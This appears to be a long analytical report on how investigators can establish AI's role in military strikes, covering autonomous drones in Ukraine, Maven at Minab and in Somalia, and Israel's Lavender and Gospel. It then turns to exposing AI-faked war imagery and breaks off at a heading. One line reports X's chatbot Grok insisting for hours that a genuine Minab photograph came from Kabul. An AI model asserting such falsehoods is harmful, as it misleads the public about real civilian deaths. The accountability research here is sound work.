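The best-documented case so far is a strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had chosen its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the newspaper's evidence, which came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

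The investigators found Jetson computers and cameras in the Molniyas that struck the city, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. A remote pilot needs video from the drone's camera. A drone that transmits nothing might still receive orders, but it can't be sending video by radio. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) puts the city about 14 kilometres from the front. Some optical fibres are longer than that and could carry the video instead, so a careful examiner would also check for a spool.

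Even if nobody was steering the drone, it might have been flying to a fixed point. DroneXL argues that a drone on a simple preset course would not need a Jetson, but it might need one to navigate. The V2U apparently uses its Jetson to navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, and the Molniya carried such pictures too.

The software is better evidence. Ukrainian officials said the computer was unencrypted, so experts could read the code and see which objects the drone's developers had trained it to attack. These probably included propane tanks, which a drone would not need to recognise if it only had to reach a set of coordinates.

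However, the code shows only what the drone could look for. Like the terrain pictures, it is on the computer before launch, so it can't show what the drone recognised that day. For that, examiners would need a log of the last seconds, such as a time-stamped entry showing that the program had found a tank in the picture and turned the drone towards it. Video from the camera, with the program's own markings, would be nearly as good.

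The drone did not reach its target. According to DroneXL, it failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Software was probably steering the drone, but nothing suggests that the software selected those three people.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had sent the drone to that particular station, where the software was to pick the exact object. Whether the weapon selected its own target therefore depends on whether the target was the station, which a person chose, or a tank at the station, which software was to choose. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon does not say how precisely a person has to specify a target.

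Reporters from The New York Times saw the wrecks of two other Molniyas and photographed the Nvidia computer in each. They did not publish a picture of the drone that killed the three people. Outsiders have confirmed that Russia fitted such computers to Molniyas, but the account of what the software does comes from Ukrainian examiners. On 3 July, before the fatal strike, Beskrestnov had reported a Molniya with a camera and computer but no control antenna. This gives the examiners' account some support, but he advises Ukraine's defence minister, so his report is not independent either.

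An independent laboratory could strengthen the evidence considerably. Anyone who can read an unencrypted computer can usually also alter its contents, so the laboratory would copy the storage first. It would then compare the code with copies from other wrecks, ideally recovered by different units in different months. This is practical because some Molniyas failed to explode and stayed largely intact. If the same target code appeared in all of them, it would be hard to attribute to one dishonest examiner.

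Examiners won't always be able to recover a drone's data. Kallenborn notes that commercial drones often have known parts and software, which makes their flight logs and video easier to recover, while military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Armies could keep secure records of each attack for inspectors, but only if they agreed to do so beforehand. The computer from the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia may have been unencrypted because they were tests. The commander of the city's air defences said the Russians were looking for mistakes to correct, and encrypting the computer would be an obvious correction.

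Nvidia doesn't sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is running its own tests of AI that selects targets, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Outsiders would need captured Ukrainian drones or help from Russian examiners to check those tests in the same way.

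### Flying through jamming

If no wreck survives, investigators may have only a video of the attack or a recording of radio signals. A drone might, for example, follow a truck round two bends while a jammer blocks the frequencies its operator would use. It can't be flying to stored coordinates, because the truck is moving. If it also has no optical cable to its operator, it must be steering itself.

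However, a person may have chosen the truck before the link failed. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that recognition software lets Ukrainian drones lock on to a target about one kilometre away in combat, and up to two in ideal conditions. The earlier limit was 300 metres. At 60 kilometres an hour, about the V2U's speed, a drone covers one kilometre in a minute. A full minute of flight without a link is therefore consistent with an operator marking the truck and then losing contact.

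Timing can sometimes rule out the possibility that a person marked the target in advance. A V2U can fly for up to an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*. If the drone could not receive commands and hit a truck that reached the area only after launch, nobody could have marked that truck beforehand. Software must have selected it, unless the drone was flying to a fixed point and the truck happened to be there. Investigators need to know when the drone took off and where the truck was at that time, which usually requires intelligence from one of the armies.

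DroneXL reports that on some of Russia's test flights of the V2U drone, a person picked the target and the software guided only the final approach, while on others the drone selected its own target. Both kinds of flight could leave the same wreckage, including the camera, and the same last ten seconds of video.

Jamming can also mislead people who listen for signals. An observer may hear nothing from a drone because it is silent or because the jammer drowns out its transmissions. The jammer may also have missed the drone's frequency, leaving an operator in control throughout. If a drone survives jamming of satellite navigation, that is even weaker evidence that no operator was in control. Such jamming does not affect the radio link, so a pilot who can see the ground may still be flying the drone.

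Investigators can look for behaviour that tracking alone would not produce. A drone that has locked on to one truck should keep following it. If the truck disappears into a tunnel and the drone turns to attack a second truck, either a person or the software has made a new choice. If radio recordings and the wreck also rule out a link to an operator, the software made that choice. Kallenborn adds that unusually quick reactions could indicate that a machine was in control. But a drone that corrects its course within a twentieth of a second may only be following a target that a person chose, so speed is better evidence that software was steering than that it selected the target.

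Repeated attacks on similar objects are ambiguous too. Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor counted 54 drone hits on petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July. That pattern is equally consistent with software trained to recognise pumps and tanks and with human pilots ordered to attack petrol stations.

### How many attacks people can direct

Kallenborn thinks it unlikely that each drone has its own operator when hundreds attack at once, but he notes that they may all be flying preprogrammed routes. Even without preset routes, a large number of drones is weaker evidence of autonomy than it seems.

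Suppose that observers record 120 attacks in 120 seconds, or one every second. Nobody can examine a target properly in one second, so it may look as though software must have made the decisions. But several people can work at the same time. If each decision takes 20 seconds, one operator can make six decisions in 120 seconds, and 20 operators can make all 120. The general formula is:

operators needed = attacks × seconds per decision ÷ seconds available

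If each decision took a minute, the same attacks would need 60 operators. If each operator had to fly one drone all the way to its target, the attacks would need 120. An army that sends out drones by the hundred can probably find that many people. The group of about six drones in Zaporizhzhia would have needed only about six pilots, so its size was not evidence of autonomy, though its radio silence was.

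The calculation also assumes that people approve targets during the attack. If a staff approved 120 targets the day before, drones could hit them all in the same second. Outsiders could not then tell from the times of the explosions how long anyone had spent on each target.

Investigators can learn more from the number of attacks if they know how many people were on duty. If a witness or a leaked roster showed that four operators had handled the 120 attacks and made every decision within those 120 seconds, the operators would have had an average of four seconds for each attack. An operator could press a button in that time but could hardly check whether a van outside a warehouse was carrying ammunition or grain.

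## Finding out whether AI recommended a target

A decision-support system that recommends targets leaves no software at the scene of an attack, and its role can stay hidden for years. It differs in this from a drone that selects its own target, which carries its software with it, so the other side may recover evidence from the wreck.

In October 2019, during a US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, American helicopters fired on a vehicle about 300 metres away. Two farm workers died, and their friend Barakat lost an arm. National Public Radio investigated the attack for years. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. In 2026, the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* revealed that American image-recognition software had detected a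 vehicle that human observers had missed, after which the ground commander called in the attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies it as the vehicle carrying Barakat. Reporters had long had a survivor, an exact location and photographs of the burnt vehicle, but none of this evidence indicated that AI had been used.

Outsiders who want to know sooner have to rely on leaks from official inquiries, on people who worked with the software, on the companies that supply it, or on statistics covering many attacks.

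### What officials said about Maven at Minab

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to search drone video for people and vehicles using software. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the programme, which includes software that recognises targets in images, from the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines data from many sources.

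The Pentagon acknowledges using Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said it had helped them identify top-priority targets in Iran and choose weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes there. If so, proof that Maven had some part in a particular strike adds little, and investigators need to know what it contributed and what people did with its output.

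The best account of the American strike on the school in Minab comes from an unreleased Pentagon review. Bloomberg published this account on 18 September 2026, citing officials involved in the review, and *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises it. US databases still listed the site as military years after the school had got its own walls and entrances. An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken.

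Some people at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence. The officials could not explain why. The Defense Department had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site before the attack.

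On this account, people had put the site in the database and mislabelled it long before Maven ranked it highly, so AI did not discover the target. Some users trusted the ranking too much. An officer drawing up the list by hand would have seen the same wrong label and might have chosen the same target. But slower work would have left more time for someone to look at a recent picture, and the officials said the pace of the opening attack, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, had reduced the time for extra checks.

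Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government had primary responsibility for the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. This change fits the officials' account that users had relied on a check that Maven did not perform, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

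CNN's sources emphasised a different failure. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, they said that senior commanders had ignored warnings about outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The same headquarters could have both ignored those warnings and trusted software too much. Anonymous officials may also have reasons to prefer one explanation. A commander might rather blame software, and Palantir has an obvious interest in blaming the data.

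Some parts of the story are therefore better supported than others. Anyone with commercial satellite pictures can confirm that the American records were out of date. Palantir's new features give some indirect support to the claim about Maven, but the claim that officers relied on it too heavily depends on what a few unnamed people told reporters.

### What the Pentagon has not released

On 12 March, within two weeks of the strike, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. A few days earlier, 46 Senate Democrats had asked for an explanation of the strike. The Pentagon has not publicly answered the question about Maven and says the investigation is still under way.

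The investigation has moved slowly since then, at least in public. An American general from outside Central Command led it, and CNN reported that the general's findings reached Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the later delay was due to the need to examine mistakes going back years. CNN's sources said that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a few officers, and that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One source said the review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation, but others called its absence unprecedented.

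On 13 July, more than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified version of the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date on 13 October. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The elections took place on 3 November, but the Pentagon had still not released the findings when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the case on 26 November.

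The most useful evidence would be the records underlying the report, which could show what Maven displayed about the site, how and why it ranked the site as it did, who approved the target, and how long that person spent on it. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, since Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human process. But "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," as Anna Mysyshyn, who researches AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September.

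Even full records might not fully explain a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Small changes in the input can produce a very different output. An investigator who ran the same query months later, on updated data or newer software, might get a different ranking. The records would have to preserve the data and software version from the day of the decision, as well as the name of the recommended target.

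### Intelligence officers on Lavender and Gospel

Insiders can describe what they witnessed even if the government publishes nothing. Details of Lavender and Gospel, Israel's target-recommendation systems, became public this way, mainly through reports by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

The November 2023 report on Gospel drew on seven anonymous current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. The April 2024 report on Lavender drew on six anonymous intelligence officers who had served during the war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. The Guardian received the six officers' accounts before that report was published and ran its own story, but its story does not independently confirm the report because both relied on the same officers.

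The officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants at its peak. The total depended on the score the army required for marking someone. About two weeks into the war, the army approved wide use of the system after staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that about 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. One officer described spending around 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the target was a man. Officers also said that in the first weeks the army would accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one low-ranking militant.

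An error rate of 10 per cent among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, if the score required for inclusion on the list stayed the same as when staff checked the sample. A lower required score would normally let in more errors. The 3,700 figure is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

The claim that officers approved names hastily depends on what they said about their own work, because the length of the list doesn't show that they rushed. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through all 37,000 in about 206 hours. But a large army could also have spent an hour on each, which would take 100 officers a little over nine 40-hour weeks.

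The Israeli army replied that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Other evidence supports the officers on some points.

| Claim | Evidence from other sources |
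|---|---|
| Gospel recommends targets at high speed | The army described the system on its own website in November 2023 |
| Software picks out suspected militants | A colonel in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described such a tool in a 2023 lecture |
| Officers could accept up to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking militant | The New York Times reported in December 2024 on an order with the same limit |
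| Lavender marked 37,000 people | No published document or log |
| An officer approved names in about 20 seconds | No published document or log |

Of all the evidence, the lecture is the hardest for the army to explain. The colonel, who led the unit's work on data science and AI, told an audience at Tel Aviv University that his team would start from known members of a group, use software to find people who resembled them, and rank the results. He said the army had used the method in the Gaza fighting of May 2021. He also said people made the decisions. He did not name Lavender, so he may have been describing a different program, and the army's account of Lavender could still be accurate. But the army can hardly maintain that it has never used AI to identify suspected militants.

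The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed military records, so its report is good evidence for the rule on civilian deaths. The army also acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. But a limit on civilian deaths applies no matter how the army finds its target, so confirming the limit does not confirm what the officers said about Lavender.

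Their accounts also describe a general practice, and seldom make it possible to establish that Lavender had flagged a given person who died in an air strike. In April 2025 The New York Times connected a different tool to a specific attack. Israeli and American officials said that software for analysing phone calls had given an approximate location for the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari, and that Israel bombed the area on 31 October 2023. Airwars counted more than 125 civilian deaths. Investigators already knew the place, date and victims, and the officials disclosed the software's role.

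The value of an insider's account depends on where that person worked. After the Minab strike, an American news site quoted a Defense Department logistics programmer who said that the department had built "a Claude-based system" into many core operational decisions. Defense One (2026) clarified that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, was one part of the larger Maven Smart System at Central Command. A logistics programmer may know which software the department has installed without having seen anyone use it to choose a target.

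### What suppliers can see

Companies that sell software or computing power to an army are outside its chain of command, and some publish reports about their customers. Contracts are also often public, and can show that an army has a system and how much it pays for it. The ceiling on the Pentagon's contract for Maven, for example, passed $1 billion in May 2025. But a contract covers years of work and doesn't show what the software recommended on a particular day.

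In early 2025, news organisations reported that Israel's army had greatly increased its use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza. The Associated Press reported that the army's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the war. After employees protested, Microsoft reviewed the matter with help from an outside firm it hired. In May 2025 it announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud and AI technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

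The same statement included a reason not to rely on that result. Microsoft said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices. It also could not see into the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. An army would probably keep its most sensitive targeting work in these places.

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped to prepare air strikes. Microsoft opened a second review. In September, it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including that Israel's Ministry of Defense used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. It cut off some services to a unit of the ministry.

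Four months after finding no evidence of harm, Microsoft was withdrawing services because information from journalists' sources had shown it where to look. Even then, the company relied on its own business records and messages and did not read what the customer had stored, citing its privacy commitments. These records can show that a customer rented a lot of storage or sent many recordings for translation, but not whether a translated call put someone on a target list.

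The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Palantir had offered Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since late 2024, on secure servers hosted by Amazon, so the model reached its users through two other companies and the government. Amodei also said that a person makes the final decision. If he did not know what Claude had done at Minab, he must have been describing how the military is supposed to work rather than what happened in that strike.

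Press accounts conflict on Claude's role. The Decoder wrote that Claude, inside Maven, had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. American and Israeli forces hit about that many targets in total that day, so the figure may be the output of the whole system rather than Claude's alone. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive part in choosing the school. Neither account is based on published logs. Palantir runs the platform and might be able to say more than Anthropic, but its public reply addressed who was responsible for the data, not which component had ranked the site.

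### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

When nobody will say what happened in a single attack, researchers can compare many attacks before and after an army adopted AI. In November 2026, Airwars published such a study with The Intercept, which titled it *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Manson, the Pentagon introduced Maven's image recognition at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia, in December 2017. The United States had been attacking al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, there for more than a decade, and Airwars has records of alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007.

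The study compares the two years up to Maven's arrival with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts, from which the deaths per 100 strikes can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
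| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The number of deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If the average number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

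Shabibi writes that the rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose, which was to find more targets faster. But he acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that firm conclusions about AI's role are "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Although the headline suggests more, his main finding is that he saw no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair challenge to people who claim it did, but the same figures are not evidence that AI caused the additional deaths.

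Months earlier, in March 2017, President Trump had reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors.

The two years before Maven therefore include about fifteen months under the strict rules and nine under the looser ones. Amnesty counted 34 American strikes in 2017 after the rules were loosened. If Airwars' list contains a similar number, more than half of its 64 strikes from before Maven took place under the looser rules, and the pace of attacks had roughly doubled before Maven arrived.

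Looser rules alone could produce the pattern that Airwars found. Suppose Maven made no difference, and 1 strike in 12 harmed civilians under the strict rules and 1 in 5 under the looser ones. Of the 64 earlier strikes, 30 took place under the strict rules and 34 under the looser ones, so about 9, or 1 in 7, would have harmed civilians. All 153 later strikes took place under the looser rules, so the rate would have risen to 1 in 5. These rates are invented, but they show that the totals are not enough to separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules.

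A change in local reporting could have a similar effect. Suppose 28 per cent of strikes harmed civilians throughout the four years, but outsiders heard about half of those cases in the first period and three quarters in the second. The recorded share would rise from 14 to 21 per cent even though strikes had become no more likely to harm civilians.

Counts of American attacks in Somalia depend on how thoroughly researchers look. When Airwars took over an earlier group's records and refined them, the number of attacks that the United States had acknowledged rose by 40 per cent, to 204, according to Somaliland Current. Applying the same methods to two periods makes comparing them fairer, but it still misses deaths that nobody reported at the time.

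Official figures would have been no better. In 2019 US Africa Command claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reported that Amnesty had found 14 civilian deaths in five of those strikes. A study based on the command's numbers would have found no civilian deaths before or after Maven, and might have concluded that AI was harmless.

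Chance could also explain the difference, because the numbers are small. If "about 1 in 7" and "more than 1 in 5" stand for roughly 9 and 31 strikes, a difference at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed. Deaths vary even more than the number of harmful strikes, because one bomb on a crowded house can kill more people than a dozen other attacks.

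Maven's capabilities at the time are also uncertain. Manson reports that its first models correctly detected objects less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the models had trained on thousands of hours of drone video from there. If analysts found the early software unreliable and ignored it, it may have had little effect.

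To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to know which strikes used it. They could then compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and in areas with similar local reporting. This could still mislead if officers used Maven mainly for crowded places where analysts struggled to follow a target. Strikes that used it would then harm more civilians because of where they took place. Researchers would have to compare attacks on similar targets in similar surroundings, and 217 strikes may be too few to divide this way.

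A second country could serve as a comparison if the looser rules took effect there at the same time but Maven arrived later. If the share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by five percentage points there and by seven in Somalia, Maven might explain the two-point difference. Iraq and Syria can't be used because Maven arrived there in the same month as in Somalia.

Studying newer versions of Maven in Somalia will be harder. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 air strikes there in 2026 by 3 December, but that it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. An army that doesn't assess the effects of its strikes cannot tell whether its software makes them better or worse. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lay in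 whether anyone checked the result afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine made the decision.

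## Detecting fabricated evidence and weighing what remains

Geolocation, shadow timing and damage mapping are useful only if the images are genuine. During the 2026 Iran war, anyone with an AI image generator could make a picture of a bombed base, and investigators had few recent satellite pictures to compare it with. Jeffrey Lewis, who teaches global security at Middlebury College, told National Public Radio that this made videos much harder to check. Investigators had to decide whether each image was authentic, and then how much several imperfect pieces of evidence proved together.

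### Fake satellite pictures and videos

Early in the US-Iran war, the Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, posted two satellite pictures that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian attack. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reports that researchers traced them to an old Google Earth picture of a US base in Bahrain. A row of cars was in exactly the same positions in the old picture and the "after" picture. The cars were very unlikely to have stayed there for a year, so somebody had made the "after" picture by altering the old one.

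Iran did attack the Bahrain base. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) notes that genuine satellite pictures showed damage there. Exposing the fake therefore did not show that the base was unharmed.

Another before-and-after pair, posted on the first day of the war, supposedly showed the damage in Bahrain. In *Inconsistencies In Before/After Image Showing Damage To US Base In Bahrain*, Schenk (2026) noticed that the "after" picture contained several buildings that were missing from the "before" picture, a difference an attack couldn't have caused.

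Some forgers were careless. A picture of burning oil fields in Qatar had the visible watermark of Gemini, Google's AI model. In a picture of the Ras Laffan refinery, every plume of smoke was at nearly the same stage, which suggested that someone had copied one plume several times. That picture came from an X account posing as MizarVision, a Chinese satellite-intelligence company that had already said it had no X account. Another fake supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed an aircraft painted on the ground. Its printed coordinates were gibberish, and Agence France-Presse detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to images.

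Many fake satellite pictures start from a real one, so finding the original is often the best way to expose them. This works only if the original is public. A government with its own satellites could alter a picture it had never published, and outsiders could not find the original.

Investigators look for the earliest copy of a video. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, examined grainy clips of an explosion and found an older, much sharper upload in which the typical errors of AI video were easier to see. Many misleading clips involved no AI. PolitiFact found that one video of a huge explosion that users had linked to the war showed a 2015 warehouse accident in Tianjin, China.

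Broadcasters in the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) exposed other fakes by examining their content. The EBU's *AI on the frontlines* describes a video of a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa, Dubai's tallest tower, in which the smoke and debris looked like a cartoon. It also describes a clip from the Israeli prime minister's official account in which Benjamin Netanyahu appeared to address Iranians in Farsi. The picture was real, but the voice was AI-generated. Netanyahu does not speak Farsi, and his lips did not quite match the words. Cartoonish smoke is a mistake of older generators, so investigators can expect fewer such clues.

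### How often detectors are right

Automatic detectors look for traces that video generators leave, such as faint patterns in the pixels or unnatural changes from one frame to the next. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested 18 detectors on 10,000 real and fake videos, including war footage. They first compressed the videos as social media platforms do. When they set each detector to flag only 1 per cent of real videos, none caught more than 15 per cent of the fakes.

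Suppose 1,000 videos of an attack are circulating and 50 are fake. At that setting, the best detector would catch about 7 of the fakes and miss the other 43. It would also wrongly flag 9 or 10 of the 950 real videos, so more than half of the videos it flagged would be real.

A looser detector setting catches more fakes but makes each flag less reliable. The detector with the best overall score caught 74 per cent of the fakes at its normal setting, but also flagged 44 per cent of the real videos. It flagged real videos far more often when they had ordinary camera faults, such as a lens hunting for focus or grain from poor light. Both are likely in phone footage of a night air raid.

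Reposting also removes the evidence that some detectors need. One detector separated real from fake videos very well before compression, with an AUC of 0.93, but did little better than guessing after platforms had re-encoded the videos five times. An investigator should therefore try to get the original file from the person who filmed the video.

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used nine AI video generators to generate continuations from the first frames of real videos of wars, disasters and other crises. A group of AI models trained to spot fakes detected 46 per cent of the generated videos on average. After the researchers simulated how videos spread online, the models detected 1.4 per cent.

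People are not a reliable substitute. Reviewers in that study recognised 53 per cent of the videos from commercial generators as fake, but only 41 per cent of those from one of them, Seedance 2.0. In a small test by Liu and colleagues, 225 people judged 22 clips and were right 55 per cent of the time. They would have done about as well by calling every clip fake. The 13 AI specialists among them did no better than the students.

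Detectors of AI-generated still images have become less accurate as generators have improved. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, found that the best available detector was 99.5 per cent accurate on images from 2022 generators but 76 per cent on those from 2026. Deliberate changes too small for people to notice reduced the accuracy of all twenty detectors tested to below 2 per cent.

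Hashmi and colleagues therefore tried a different method, which certifies a picture as authentic only if no known generator can reproduce it closely. Pictures that fail this test may be real or fake. As generators improve, the method can certify fewer real pictures. Of 3,000 pictures from Reddit, a 2022 generator failed to reproduce 1,116, but generators from 2024 failed on only 55 to 79.

Satellite pictures raise a further problem because cameras and processing differ so much between satellites. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, trained five detectors on real and fake overhead pictures. The two best were 99 per cent accurate on sources and generators included in their training data, but only 81 and 82 per cent accurate when both were new. Finding the altered part of a picture, as an investigator would need to do if someone added a fake crater to a real picture of a base, was harder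 still. One program scored 0.95 out of 1 on the kind of edits it was trained on, but 0.27 on a more varied set.

A detector's result is best used as a reason to look further. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends thinking carefully about the fakes that detectors will inevitably miss, particularly when people highly trust a detector. An editor who trusts the detector may stop checking a video after it passes.

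### What provenance records can prove

A provenance record is signed data, attached to an image or video, that describes the file's origin and edits. The camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and then signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact file. Under the C2PA standard, whose records are known as Content Credentials, editing programs can add signed entries for later changes.

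A valid record shows which key signed the file and that it hasn't been changed since. The caption could still be false, the scene staged, or the camera pointed at a screen. A signed photograph of the missile parts on the desk in Minab could have shown which camera took it and, if the clock was right, when, but not where in the compound the parts had landed.

The lack of a record proves very little, because ordinary processing strips records from files, as Hashmi and colleagues note, and anyone can run a generator that adds neither records nor watermarks. Finding SynthID in a picture is good evidence that somebody used Google's AI, but its absence doesn't rule out other generators. Even a watermark needs interpreting, since a photographer may have used AI to brighten a real picture, or an opponent may have run a real picture through a generator to discredit it.

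In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) want cameras and phones to create provenance records by default and platforms to stop removing them. They also stress the risk to witnesses. During the protests of January 2026, Iranian guards searched phones at checkpoints and detained people who had protest footage. A record that identifies the person who filmed could be as dangerous as the footage itself. Apps such as ProofMode and Tella let witnesses control what identifying data they attach, but investigators learn less about who made the recording when witnesses withhold that data.

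### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Once people know fakes are common, they can dismiss genuine evidence by calling it AI-generated. Legal scholars named this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2018. After the Minab strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. Some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic. Reuters' satellite pictures of the cemetery independently supported it by showing fresh graves.

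A fake of the same burials was also circulating. Full Fact found that it did not match the pictures from Iranian state media, and that the earliest account it could find posting the fake had acknowledged using AI. Someone who had seen the fake exposed might reasonably have doubted the real photograph too.

Some accusers used false forensic evidence. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) examines photographs that Erfan Kouchari took after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. A user on X published coloured "heatmaps" that supposedly proved the photographs were AI-generated. Two specialists said the heatmaps did not look like a real detector's output, and one thought AI had generated them. A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position, and that recording was much better evidence than any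 heatmap.

Another account misapplied error level analysis, a real technique that compresses a picture again and looks for areas that change differently from the rest, which can be a sign of editing. The account used it on a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran. Taking a screenshot adds its own compression marks, so the result could not show whether the photograph had been edited. The account's thread still drew more than 600,000 views.

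Chatbots added to the confusion. X's chatbot, Grok, insisted for hours that a genuine photograph from Minab was an old one from Kabul.

These false accusations also make it hard to measure how common AI fakes are. Brookings counted more than 5,000 notes on X that mentioned AI-generated content in the first weeks of the war, a record. Volunteers write these notes to add context to other people's posts, and some may have wrongly labeled real pictures as AI-generated, so the count measures suspected rather than actual use of AI.

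### How The Washington Post checked Iran's satellite pictures

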